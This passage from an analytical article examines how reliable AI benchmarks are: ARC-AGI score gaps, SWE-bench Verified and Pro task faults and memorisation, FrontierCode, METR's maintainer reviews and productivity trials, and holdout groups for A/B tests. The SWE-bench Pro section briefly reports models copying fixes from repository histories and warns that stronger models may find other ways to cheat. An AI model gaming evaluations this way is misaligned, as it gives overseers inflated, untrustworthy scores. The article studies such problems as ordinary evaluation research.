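| The ARChitects | 16.94% | 16.53% | −0.4 |
| MindsAI | 15.42% | 12.64% | −2.8 |
| Guillermo Barbadillo | 11.94% | 6.53% | −5.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.33% (public) | 7.78% (semi-private) | −5.6 |

All four scores fell, which is weak evidence of some overfitting. With 120 tasks in each set, chance alone would typically produce a difference of almost 4 points for Barbadillo's entry. The three teams are also in the table because they ranked high on the earlier leaderboard, so selection inflation would make their scores fall a little.

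The result for GPT-5.6 Sol is odder because it did worse on the semi-private ARC-AGI-3 tasks than on the public ones. ARC Prize considers the public tasks harder, so it expects models to do better on the semi-private set. The public tasks may have reached Sol's training data, or they may have suited the model better.

ARC Prize uses such gaps to decide whether to accept a score from an outside team. It allows a difference of up to 10 points on ARC-AGI-1, 3 on ARC-AGI-2 and 15 on ARC-AGI-3. The 15-point limit is too loose for a system that scores 8%, since any public score from 0 to 23% is within it. The 3-point limit is strict enough to reject a system that hasn't overfit. If both sets were random draws of 120 tasks, such a system would exceed the limit about two times in three if it solved half the tasks. The organisers matched the difficulty of the two sets, which should make these rejections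 rarer.

They also watch how the gap between public and semi-private scores changes over time. If public scores are normally higher and the gap narrows, the semi-private tasks may have leaked. This check stops working once models solve nearly everything in both sets, because the gap then closes whether or not anything leaked.

### Better at reasoning, or better at ARC?

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won the ARC-AGI-2 contest in December 2026 with 91.25% on the private tasks. The winning score a year earlier was 24.03%. Chance typically moves a score like Chen's by less than 3 points, so luck explains very little of the rise. Three other teams passed 85%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system in which several coding agents write and test a program for each puzzle. Its best entry reached 87.22% on the leaderboard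 that competitors could see, which Frieder attributes to many complementary choices rather than a single idea.

These systems have clearly become much better at ARC puzzles, but it is harder to say whether their general reasoning has improved as much. Chollet and colleagues believe that commercial models have overfitted to ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 despite the private tasks. Their best evidence comes from the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. Given a puzzle as rows of numbers, in a prompt that didn't mention ARC or colours, the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches ARC's colour code. It had apparently seen a lot of ARC material in training.

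As with GSM1k, new puzzles of the same kind would not reveal such practice. Chollet and colleagues can't tell how large its effect is, or whether any company intended it. The 2025 winners had trained heavily on artificial puzzles. The rules allow this, and it may well teach a useful skill, but a narrower one than the test is meant to measure.

### A new format lasts five months

ARC-AGI-3, released in late March 2026, changed the format as well as the tasks. It consists of small games. Zeng and colleagues explain that an agent sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and a list of permitted actions, but nobody tells it the rules or the goal. To get full marks, it must finish every level in no more actions than a typical person needs on a first try.

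GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. This doesn't prove that earlier ARC scores were inflated, because the games require exploration and memory that the static puzzles don't. The best verified semi-private score was still 7.78% in July, but GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on 3 September, a little over five months after the launch.

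That score depended on the setup. When the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, its best score was 62.7%. With OpenAI's memory features, which preserve hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories, it reached 99.9%. The choice of reasoning level mattered much less with these features. The six levels averaged 98.3%, so picking the best one raised the headline figure by 1.6 points.

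Faisal reports that by December the newer GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with those features and 70.3% without them. Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest in the simpler setup, with 81.2%. Secret tasks therefore can't show which model is best until someone decides how much of the surrounding software counts. That decision is easier for a product team, which should test the model inside the software that customers will use.

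The software around a model can also overfit. Zeng and colleagues built a program that makes a model write each game's rules as code and test them. With it, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games, up from 13.33%. ARC Prize has not verified this result. The method also used stronger settings to rerun every game that had scored below 80 and kept the higher score, so the result partly reflects luck. According to ARC Prize, a prize-winning competitor in the ARC-AGI-3 contest found that checks on public games did not reliably predict leaderboard scores. This competitor's software could generate several possible moves and choose among them, but these features were switched off in its best run.

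The best contest entry, which had to run offline, scored 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027.

### Do private tests last longer?

Benchmarks often become saturated, meaning that top systems score too similarly for the benchmark to separate them. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 text benchmarks, mostly drawn from AI companies' reports and widely cited papers, and found that 29 were saturated. Older benchmarks were saturated more often, and those put together by experts were saturated less often. Keeping the test questions private made little difference.

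Their measure compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

saturation index = e^(−R²)

SE is the standard error of the difference, roughly how much the difference typically varies by chance. An index near 1 means the top five are tied within the noise, and an index near 0 means they are clearly separated.

Suppose the best model scores 92% and the fifth best 88% on a test with 400 questions. The usual standard error is about 2.1 points, which gives a saturation index of 0.03. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of questions, so that a few enormous benchmarks don't distort the comparison, and so treat 400 questions as 20. This raises the standard error to 9.5 points and the index to 0.84, which moves the benchmark from "low" to "high" saturation. When they tried the full number of questions, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category,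 out of five, although the order of the benchmarks changed little.

The index also doesn't depend on how high the scores are. If the five best models all scored between 0.2% and 1% on 100 tasks, the index would be about 0.95, even though the models solved almost none of the tasks. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation and reserve "saturation" for scores near the ceiling, but they concede that the two are hard to separate in practice.

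Only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is far too few to tell whether secrecy works. Even if private tests were half as likely to saturate as public ones (24% against 48%), two or more of the four would still be saturated about a quarter of the time, and the two groups would look alike.

Even a much larger sample would not settle the matter. A benchmark can saturate because leaked answers inflated the scores or because models learned to do the tasks, and the index would be the same in either case. Chen's system solved over 90% of a private set, which makes the set less useful but does not show that its secrecy failed. A better test of secrecy would be to track the same models on public and private tasks of equal difficulty and check whether their scores rise faster on the public ones.

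### Who holds the questions?

When test questions are secret, outsiders also have to trust whoever holds them. The best-known dispute over this concerns FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Most people learned only then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to a large share of its problems and solutions. Epoch AI admitted that it should have been more open. It said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch AI was holding back a separate set to check OpenAI's scores independently.

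Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the problems. But a company can keep a promise not to train on questions and still use the scores to choose among versions of a model. A test set the company can't run is a better safeguard, because it would reveal inflated scores from both training and selection.

The question matters less now for Tier 4, the benchmark's hardest level, where OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 98%. If at least a fifth of the problems used for that score were unseen, the model must have solved at least 90% of the unseen ones.

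In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues propose keeping a benchmark's content private, such as its questions and answers, but publishing its design. The design covers what the benchmark is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does, so people would have to take less on trust. The SAT, an American college admissions test, already works roughly this way. Its owner keeps the questions confidential but publishes specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades.

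Truong and colleagues point out that AI tests need stricter secrecy than the SAT because a company can store every question that someone sends to its model. They also warn of conflicts of interest when an organisation both ranks models and sells services to their makers. These points are consistent with the saturation study, on which two of the same researchers worked, because a private test can give trustworthy scores and still stop distinguishing between the best models.

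Truong and colleagues would allow a benchmark to hide its rule for marking answers, which they count as content. This part of their proposal seems less wise, because outsiders would have trouble noticing when a grader rejects correct answers for their format, as happened with one model on GSM8K. ARC Prize hides its tasks but publishes its testing code, which seems a better choice.

Published rules also let people check whether an organisation follows them. ARC Prize's policy limits a semi-private run to $10,000, but its GPT-6 Astra runs cost about $17,000 to $50,000 each, and ARC Prize gives no reason for the exception. The higher spending probably did no harm, but if the policy were secret, nobody outside the organisation would know that the runs had exceeded the limit.

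### A secret set inside a company

A company with many product teams could divide its tests in a similar way. Developers would use an open suite every day. A separate evaluation group would run a semi-private set on versions nearly ready for release and report only the total score. The group would reserve a private set for a few checks a year, such as comparing the current product with the version from six months earlier. If the product uses another company's model, even the private questions will reach that company's servers, so the contract should forbid that company from keeping them.

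The evaluation group should also count how often anyone uses each test set. ARC-AGI-1's organisers had to estimate after the fact that their set had produced 10,000 scores. A company can log every run, including reruns at other settings, and record who saw the result. It can also decide in advance how many results to release from a set before the set becomes practice material, using limits like those worked out for test servers.

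The group needs some independence too. ARC Prize doesn't give sponsors access to its hidden tasks, and staff with a stake in an AI company take no part in decisions about testing it. Three outside academics review its methods, though not every result. Inside a company, the group could report to a manager whose bonus doesn't depend on launches, and product teams would have no power to order a rerun or withhold a bad score. Product teams should still be able to suggest new kinds of tasks, since they know best what users ask for.

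A private set of 120 tasks would probably be too small. The ten teams with their fifty worthless variants reported gains that added up to about 12 points. If the company shipped all ten winners together, they could change almost half of the individual results. On 120 tasks, chance would then typically shift the measured difference from the old release by about 6 points, making a true gain of zero hard to tell from a gain of 12. With 500 tasks, the typical error falls to 3 points, which is small enough to show that most of the reported gain is missing, but not which team's change failed.

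## SWE-bench Verified and its replacement by newer tasks

ARC Prize can keep its puzzles secret because it writes them itself. The main benchmarks for coding agents reuse real repairs to open-source software, which programmers discuss and publish online. OpenAI released the best known of these, SWE-bench Verified, in August 2024 and stopped relying on it in February 2026. Five months later, OpenAI also withdrew its support for the benchmark it had recommended as a replacement.

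### How a task works

Every task comes from a problem that was reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects and later fixed. The model receives the report, called an issue, and the project's code from just before the fix. It then writes a patch, a set of changes to the code.

A patch succeeds only if it passes every hidden test taken from the programmer's own fix. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. Others already pass and should keep passing, to show that the patch has broken nothing else.

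One task concerns SymPy, a mathematics library. A user noticed that a function for solving equations in modular arithmetic (arithmetic with remainders) sometimes left out the solution x = 0. The model has to find the function and fix it.

The original SWE-bench (2023) had 2,294 tasks, but some had vague descriptions or tests that could fail a correct patch. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented a more reliable set of 500, chosen from 1,699 tasks that software engineers had reviewed, with three people checking each one. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) reports that 161 of the 500 need changes to only one or two lines. Epoch AI describes the benchmark as mainly a test of fixing simple bugs in a few well-known projects.

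### Tests that reject correct patches

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures. OpenAI took 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six engineers review each one. The reviews found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%).

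In 49 of the 82, the tests required details that the issue never mentioned. One task is to improve the diagrams made by Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so they crash on a patch that solves the problem but gives the function another name. In another 26, the tests checked for extra behavior. In the SymPy task, for example, the programmer had fixed three issues at once and the tests cover all three, but the model receives the description of only one. The remaining seven had other faults.

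The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If none of them can be solved from the description alone, a model with no prior knowledge of the problems could score at most 83.6%, less than 3 points above the best models' scores at the time.

The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI examined only problems that o3 tended to fail. Selecting problems this way helps find tests that are too strict, but it tends to miss tests that are too lenient, because a bad patch that passes a lenient test is counted as a success.

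### Signs of training on the answers

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require an `edit_only` parameter that the task description does not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it had memorized the parameter from a later version of Django, the web framework it was repairing. It may have solved some of the other 30 by lucky guesses. Solving all 31 tasks adds 6.2 points to a model's score, about as much as the best score had risen in six months.

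OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt three models about every task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 had access to the answers, so another model checked that its prompts didn't reveal too much. GPT-5.2 described the exact change that had fixed one Django bug. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a task's description and its fix when given only the task's ID.

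OpenAI concluded that all the models it tested had been trained on at least some of the problems and solutions. It did not publish how many tasks each model had memorised, so the total effect on scores is unknown. The evidence is reason enough to distrust a lead of a few points near the top, but it doesn't show that most of the earlier progress came from memorisation.

The two faults also make each other worse. A model that has memorised the Pylint fix will use the name `get_annotation` and pass, whereas a model that has never seen the fix would choose that name only by chance. On such tasks, the benchmark penalises the model with the cleaner training data. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

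### Scoring models on newer tasks

Benchmark owners can avoid leaked answers without keeping anything secret if they use tasks newer than a model's training data. LiveCodeBench, which Ganhotra (2026) discusses in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, collects programming problems and groups them by date. SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live apply the idea to issues from real projects. According to *Live-SWE-agent* (2025), software agents collect the issues and set up the code for both, work that people mostly did by hand for the original SWE-bench.

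Dated tasks also make it possible to test for contamination, but one model scoring lower on tasks created after its training data ends is not enough to show it. Suppose model A's training data ends in June and model B's in December.

| Model | Problems from January to June | Problems from July to December | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 48% | −12 |
| B | 62% | 58% | −4 |

Model B could have seen both groups of problems, so its 4-point drop suggests that the later ones are a little harder. Greater difficulty doesn't explain the other 8 or so points of Model A's drop, and contamination is a likely cause. This assumes that harder problems would have lowered both scores equally.

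Ganhotra cites a related comparison from 2024, in which Riddell, Ni and Cohan sorted problems from two older sets of short programming exercises by how closely they resembled text in the training data. Models did better on the exercises that most resembled the training data than on those that least resembled it, with gaps of 32 to 62.5%. Contamination probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the exercises that appear most often online may also be the easiest.

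Rotating tasks by date has limits. A new issue in Django still involves code that is common in every large model's training data. Each batch of tasks also stays fresh only until developers train the next model on newer data. Recent batches are also small. A company that gets 40 suitable tasks a month from its own bug fixes would have 120 after three months, and a score of 50% on them would have a standard error of 4.6 percentage points.

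### SWE-bench Pro's public and private code

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations, had released it in September 2025. Its tasks are larger, with reference solutions that change an average of 107 lines across four files. The task descriptions also list the names and behavior that the tests expect, to avoid faults like the one in the Pylint task.

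Deng and colleagues divided the 1,865 tasks into three parts:

- **Public:** 731 tasks from 11 open-source projects, which anyone can download.
- **Held-out:** 858 similar tasks from 12 other open-source projects, which Scale AI keeps private to check for overfitting later.
- **Commercial:** 276 tasks from 18 private codebases that Scale AI bought from startups. It publishes the scores but not the tasks.

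The open-source projects in the first two parts have copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes software based on the code to share it on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expected AI companies to avoid training on such code for legal reasons. The commercial code is better protected because it was never online.

The table compares the public and commercial scores. The public scores come from runs limited to 50 steps and $2 per task.

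| Model | Public tasks | Commercial tasks | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning effort) | 25.9% | 15.7% | −10.2 |
| GPT-5 (medium effort) | 23.3% | 14.9% | −8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 17.8% | −4.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6% | 9.1% | −8.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 13.5% | 10.1% | −3.4 |
| GPT-4o | 4.9% | 3.6% | −1.3 |

Every model did worse on the commercial code than on the public tasks. This could be because the public tasks were contaminated or because the commercial tasks are harder, and Deng and colleagues favour the second explanation. Opus 4.1 overtook GPT-5 on the commercial code, which could mean that GPT-5 had benefited more from familiar code in the public tasks. However, a score near 16% on 276 tasks typically varies by about 2 points by chance, so the change in order is weak evidence of this.

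The held-out tasks would give a cleaner comparison because they mirror the public ones. Lower scores on the held-out tasks would suggest that developers had tuned their models to the public ones. But Deng and colleagues published no held-out scores. The held-out tasks also come from code that is online, so similar scores would not prove that models had never seen the fixes.

The budget for each run mattered more than the choice of code. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 17.6% of the public tasks in one set of runs and 42.7% of the same tasks in another, for which Deng and colleagues mention no cost limit.

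### Audits of the replacement

*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, posted on the forum LessWrong within a day of OpenAI's recommendation, describes an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, with analysis by Claude. The most common fault was that tests were too lenient. One task is to let people register on a website without an email address, but both of its tests supply one. In another task, a correct patch fails because the tests require buggy behavior. The project's programmers had accidentally made the operator "is not one of" behave exactly like "is one of", and the benchmark's tests date from before they noticed.

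OpenAI published its own audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, in July 2026. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated each flagged task, and a researcher who reviewed their findings judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the public set). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and this second review found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation.

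By then the best public score was 80.3%, which is suspiciously high for a benchmark with so many broken tasks. In the engineers' review, 9.4% of all tasks had lenient tests as their main fault, which made them too easy. About 24.7% had faults that made them unfairly hard, such as strict tests or missing requirements. If those tasks were impossible to solve honestly, no legitimate score could exceed 75.3%. The best model must therefore have passed at least 5%, or about 37 tasks, despite such faults. The surrounding code may have contained clues to what the tests required, or the model may have been exposed to the answers.

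The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that models copied solutions from the projects' version histories. For the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, researchers blocked access to GitHub, which hosts most open-source code, and warned that stronger models might find other ways to cheat.

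When OpenAI questioned models about SWE-bench Pro in February, it found fewer and milder signs of memorisation than on SWE-bench Verified, and no model recited a complete fix. But Ganhotra points out that in April, OpenAI noted beside its own SWE-bench Pro score that AI companies had seen evidence of memorisation.

The speed of progress is also doubtful. OpenAI writes that the best models went from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The starting figure matches GPT-5's result under the $2 limit, and the best score in Deng and colleagues' other runs was 43.6%, so a large part of the 57-point rise may come from a more generous setup.

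Ganhotra proposes a rule of "no leaderboard without an audit trail" for all such benchmarks. The benchmark's owner would publish what reviewers checked and removed, any unstated requirements in the tests, and a second score on the cleaner tasks. OpenAI did not release its verdicts on individual tasks in either audit, so others can't recalculate scores without the broken tasks. Ganhotra would apply the rule to companies' internal benchmarks too. A product team could start by having someone read the tests behind its most frequent failures and a random sample of its successes.

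### Linking scores from two test sets

Replacing a benchmark also makes progress harder to track, because scores on the old and new benchmarks can't be compared directly. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* reports that the same top models scored over 70% on SWE-bench Verified and about 23% on SWE-bench Pro. A company that replaces its own tests has the same problem on a smaller scale.

Suppose release A solved 80% of a company's old suite. The company then writes a new suite of 500 tasks, and release B solves 72% of it. To find out whether B is worse, the company can link the two suites in two ways:

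1. **Reference model.** The company runs release A on the new suite, and it solves 66%. B is therefore 6 points better than A, and the new suite is 14 points harder for A than the old one was. On the old scale, B would score about 86%.
2. **Shared questions.** The company keeps 100 old tasks in the new suite. A had solved 78 of them and B solves 84, which also suggests a 6-point gain.

The reference model gives the more precise estimate of the gain. If A and B have different results on 10% of tasks, chance typically moves the measured gain by about 1.4 points with all 500 tasks and by about 3 points with the 100 shared ones. The shared tasks are also the oldest, so teams have had the most time to tune the product to them and models are most likely to have been trained on them. But the shared tasks may be the only option if the supplier of release A's model has withdrawn it.

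Both methods are less reliable when the new test affects some systems more than others. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) gives scores for eight models on two versions of a coding benchmark. The company, which makes the coding agent Devin, made the tasks larger and the grading stricter in October 2026.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | −9.1 |
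| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | −10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | −26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | −19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | −21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | −22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | −26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | −24.6 |

If Cognition had used only Opus 5.5 as a reference, it would have concluded that the new version was 9 points harder. With Kimi K3, the answer would have been almost 27. A straight line fitted to all eight models does better:

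new score = 2.47 × old score − 91.4

The line comes within 3 points of the actual score for seven models but predicts 32% for SWE-2, which scored 24%. Linking can reveal such an exception but not its cause. SWE-2 may have fitted the old tasks unusually well, or it may be weak at the larger changes that the new ones require. The line also can't be trusted outside the range of the data, since it predicts a negative score for any model below 37% on the old version. A company that replaces its suite should therefore run several old releases on the new tasks, including some close in quality to the current product.

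### Would a maintainer accept the patch?

Even a fair test on unseen code checks only whether a patch works. A project's maintainers also care whether the code is readable, follows the project's conventions and leaves other parts alone. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measured the size of this coverage gap.

In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project, and merging it adds the change to the project. The maintainers did not know which patches came from AI. They accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave their reasons.

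Maintainers can be inconsistent reviewers, so METR also gave them 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years before. They accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided every model's acceptance rate by 0.68. For example, a model with a 34% acceptance rate gets an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, the models still scored 24 points lower on average than they did on the automated tests. Without it, the difference was 35 points. Roughly half of the patches that passed every hidden test would not have been merged into the projects. Some had poor style, but others broke different code or failed to fix the reported problem.

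The adjustment is uncertain because it depends on 47 patches. In a sample of that size, chance typically moves a rate like 68% by about 7 points. An acceptance rate of 34% would be adjusted to 56% with a baseline of 61%, and to 45% with a baseline of 75%. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty.

METR also looked for the opposite error by showing maintainers 31 patches that had failed the tests. These covered 27 issues, and a maintainer would accept a failed patch for only one of them. This does not necessarily contradict OpenAI's finding that many tests are too strict, because 27 issues are too few to rule out an error rate close to 20%, and OpenAI had deliberately looked at the problems most likely to have faulty tests.

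The gap between test scores and acceptance doesn't mean that AI models can't write acceptable patches. They had one attempt each, while a human programmer usually gets comments and tries again. Newer models may also do better. Acceptance rose by about 10 points a year less than test scores did, so the gap may have been growing, but this difference mostly disappeared when METR counted only models that were the best when released.

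A team that builds a coding agent could run the same check on its own releases. If a new version gains 5 points on the tests but reviewers don't accept more of its patches, the people who use the code have not benefited from the gain.

### FrontierCode

FrontierCode is meant to capture maintainers' judgment once and then apply it automatically, because asking them to review every patch from every model would be slow and expensive. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, which Cognition released in June. More than 20 open-source developers wrote its 150 tasks for projects they maintain and spent over 40 hours on each task.

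For every task, the maintainer lists the conditions that a patch should meet. Some are blockers, which a patch must meet for the maintainer to merge it. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is a weighted total of the conditions it meets.

Several of the checks address faults in older benchmarks. If a patch uses a different function name from the reference solution, a language model can adapt the tests to it, so a correct answer to the Pylint task would no longer crash. Another check runs the agent's own tests on the original, faulty code, where they should fail, because a test that passes there has not detected the fault. A third limits which files the agent may change. For style, a language model compares the patch with written instructions.

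The standard can be strict enough to reject a patch that another maintainer might accept. In one task, a program printed warnings from many places in its code, and the agent had to send them all through one new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The output was identical, but the patch failed a blocker because a later change to the function would have affected only the first line.

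FrontierCode 2.0 keeps this method but draws on 55% more projects and has 43% more blockers. More blockers lower the scores even if models write equally good code. If a model meets each blocker 95% of the time and its failures are independent, it passes a task with 10 blockers 60% of the time and a task with 14 blockers 49% of the time. Cognition also added checks for thoroughness, such as whether an agent that fixes a bug in one place finds the same bug elsewhere.

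Claude Opus 5.5's score of 45.5% is a weighted total, so it does not mean that maintainers would merge 45.5% of its patches. The standard may also be higher than the one projects use in practice. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change that the project merged, partly because reviewers had found subtle faults in the original. Lu and colleagues also report no blind comparison like the one METR made with new decisions by maintainers, which would show how often FrontierCode's verdict matches a real reviewer's. METR's 68% suggests that even reviewers would often disagree with each other.

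Lu and colleagues claim an 81% improvement over SWE-bench Pro, but they describe it once as fewer false positives (bad patches that pass) and elsewhere as fewer false positives and false negatives (good patches that fail). Cognition also has an interest in the results because it sells a coding agent. It keeps the tasks private but lets any model developer request an evaluation, so repeated use could still make the benchmark less useful. Secrecy would not prevent saturation either, as ARC Prize's private tasks show.

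### Does the work get done faster?

A patch can be good enough to merge without saving any time, for instance if writing the request and checking the result takes as long as doing the job by hand. METR has run randomised trials to measure whether AI saves developers time. In the first half of 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval, 2% to 39% longer). At the time, the best models could already solve about half of SWE-bench Verified.

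A second trial began in August 2025, and *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues) reported its results in February 2026. Ten developers from the first trial now finished tasks 18% faster with AI, and 47 new participants were 4% faster. Both confidence intervals extend to tasks taking 9% longer, so neither result rules out a slowdown.

The trial probably underestimates the benefit. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they held back some tasks for the same reason. The developers and tasks with the most to gain from AI were therefore the most likely to be missing. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made it harder to attract people. Some participants worked on something else while an agent was running, so their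 recorded times were unreliable. METR thought it likely that AI was speeding developers up by early 2026 but called its data very weak evidence of the size of the speedup.

The latest follow-up avoids this problem by giving everyone the same task and access to AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains language models. They were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

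This pilot found that a better model improved people's work, not just a benchmark score. But it used only one task, which had a clear numerical goal that much software work lacks. It also compared two AI models, so its result can't be compared with those of the earlier studies of work with and without AI.

Saving time on one task may also not make the rest of the company more productive. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compared 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools raised coding productivity, but firms' software output rose by less. With AI agents, this was because code reviews took longer and included more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes. A team that counts only the patches its agent completes would miss this extra review work, so it could also record how long reviewers spend on each patch and how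 often they ask for changes.

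## Holdout groups that measure all shipped changes together

A holdout group is a small, randomly chosen group of users who stay on the old version of a product for months while everyone else gets the changes the company ships. Comparing the two groups works like an ordinary A/B test, except that it measures the combined effect of all the changes. This is a better method than adding up the gains measured for each change, because that total is often too large to believe.

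### Why separate gains do not add up

Martini (2023), in *Holdouts*, lists several reasons why the sum of the individual test results is usually too high. Martini thinks selection inflation can be the strongest, since a company mostly ships the changes that tested well.

Suppose the true effects of a company's proposed changes on weekly use average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.5%. Each A/B test adds a random error with a standard deviation of 1%. The measured effects then have a variance of 0.25 + 1, and only the 0.25 comes from real differences between the changes. If both the effects and the errors follow normal distributions, the best estimate of a change's true effect is

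measured effect × 0.25 / (0.25 + 1) = 0.2 × measured effect

A change that seemed to add 2% should add about 0.4%. The same fraction applies to every result, so the shipped changes together deliver a fifth of their measured gain, no matter how strict the company is about what it ships. The table shows what to expect from 100 tests.

| Error of each test | Rule for shipping | Changes shipped | Sum of measured gains | True total gain |
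|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Any gain | 50 | 45% | 9% |
| 1% | Gain of at least two standard errors | 4 | 9% | 2% |
| 0.5% | Any gain | 50 | 28% | 14% |
| 0.5% | Gain of at least two standard errors | 8 | 10% | 5% |

The stricter rule makes the sum look more believable, but it discards most of the real improvement. Larger tests raise the share of the reported gain that is real, from a fifth to a half in this example. But halving the error takes four times as many users per test, so a company with a fixed number of users could run only 25 tests. If it shipped every change that showed a gain, those 25 tests would yield a true total of about 3.5%, compared with 9% from the 100 smaller ones. Inflated reports are therefore not a good reason to run fewer tests, at least if the company has plenty of ideas and changes are easy to ship. The inflation matters when someone uses the total to plan budgets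 or reward teams.

A second reason is that changes can interfere with each other. Etsy's *Understanding the collective impact of experiments* gives an invented example set in its online marketplace. One team makes the navigation bar orange so that people notice it, and another makes the shopping cart icon orange for the same reason. Either change might help on its own, but together they make the cart hard to find. Some interactions are harder to foresee, because search results, ads and recommendations compete for the same shoppers' attention.

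Companies disagree about how often this matters. Martini cites evidence from Microsoft that unexpected interactions are rare and tiny. But Spotify's *What is a Holdout Group?* reports cases in which features that did well individually had a negative effect when combined over months. Interactions could explain those cases, but so could harmful changes that had lucky test results, or changes whose benefits wore off.

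The third reason is that novelty fades. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a paper based on a workshop of 26 experts from online platforms and universities, describes a Pinterest test of notification badges. The badges raised the number of daily users by 7% at first, but the effect later shrank to 2.5%. If Pinterest had added the 7% to its yearly total, it would have counted almost three times the badges' lasting effect.

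Teams can also make the sum less accurate through improper testing and reporting. Martini mentions extending a test until the result becomes significant, reporting results only for a group of users for whom the change worked, and removing outliers after seeing the data.

### How to run one

Etsy runs a new holdout group every quarter, in four steps:

1. It randomly sets aside a small share of its traffic, 8% in its illustration. These users get none of the quarter's experiments or new features.
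2. Teams run their A/B tests on the other 92% and release the winning changes to all of it.
3. At the end of the quarter, Etsy randomly picks half of the holdout group and gives these users all the winning changes at once.
4. It compares the two halves for several weeks.

None of these users took part in the original tests, so the luck in those tests can't carry over to this comparison. The result also includes any interactions between the changes.

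GrowthBook, which sells software for experiments, instead keeps the whole holdout group on the old version and compares it with a sample of ordinary users. These users have had months to get used to the changes, whereas half of Etsy's group gets a quarter's changes on the same day and may need time to adjust. But ordinary users have also been through the experiments that failed, so GrowthBook's result includes any lasting effects of those.

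GrowthBook's design is also more precise. Suppose a product has a million users, half of whom return on a given day, and the company holds out 5% of them. The difference in return rate between these 50,000 people and everyone else typically varies by 0.23 percentage points through chance alone. If the company instead splits the 50,000 in half and compares the halves, the difference typically varies by 0.45 points. A real gain of 1 point would be easy to distinguish from chance with the first comparison, but only barely distinguishable with the second.

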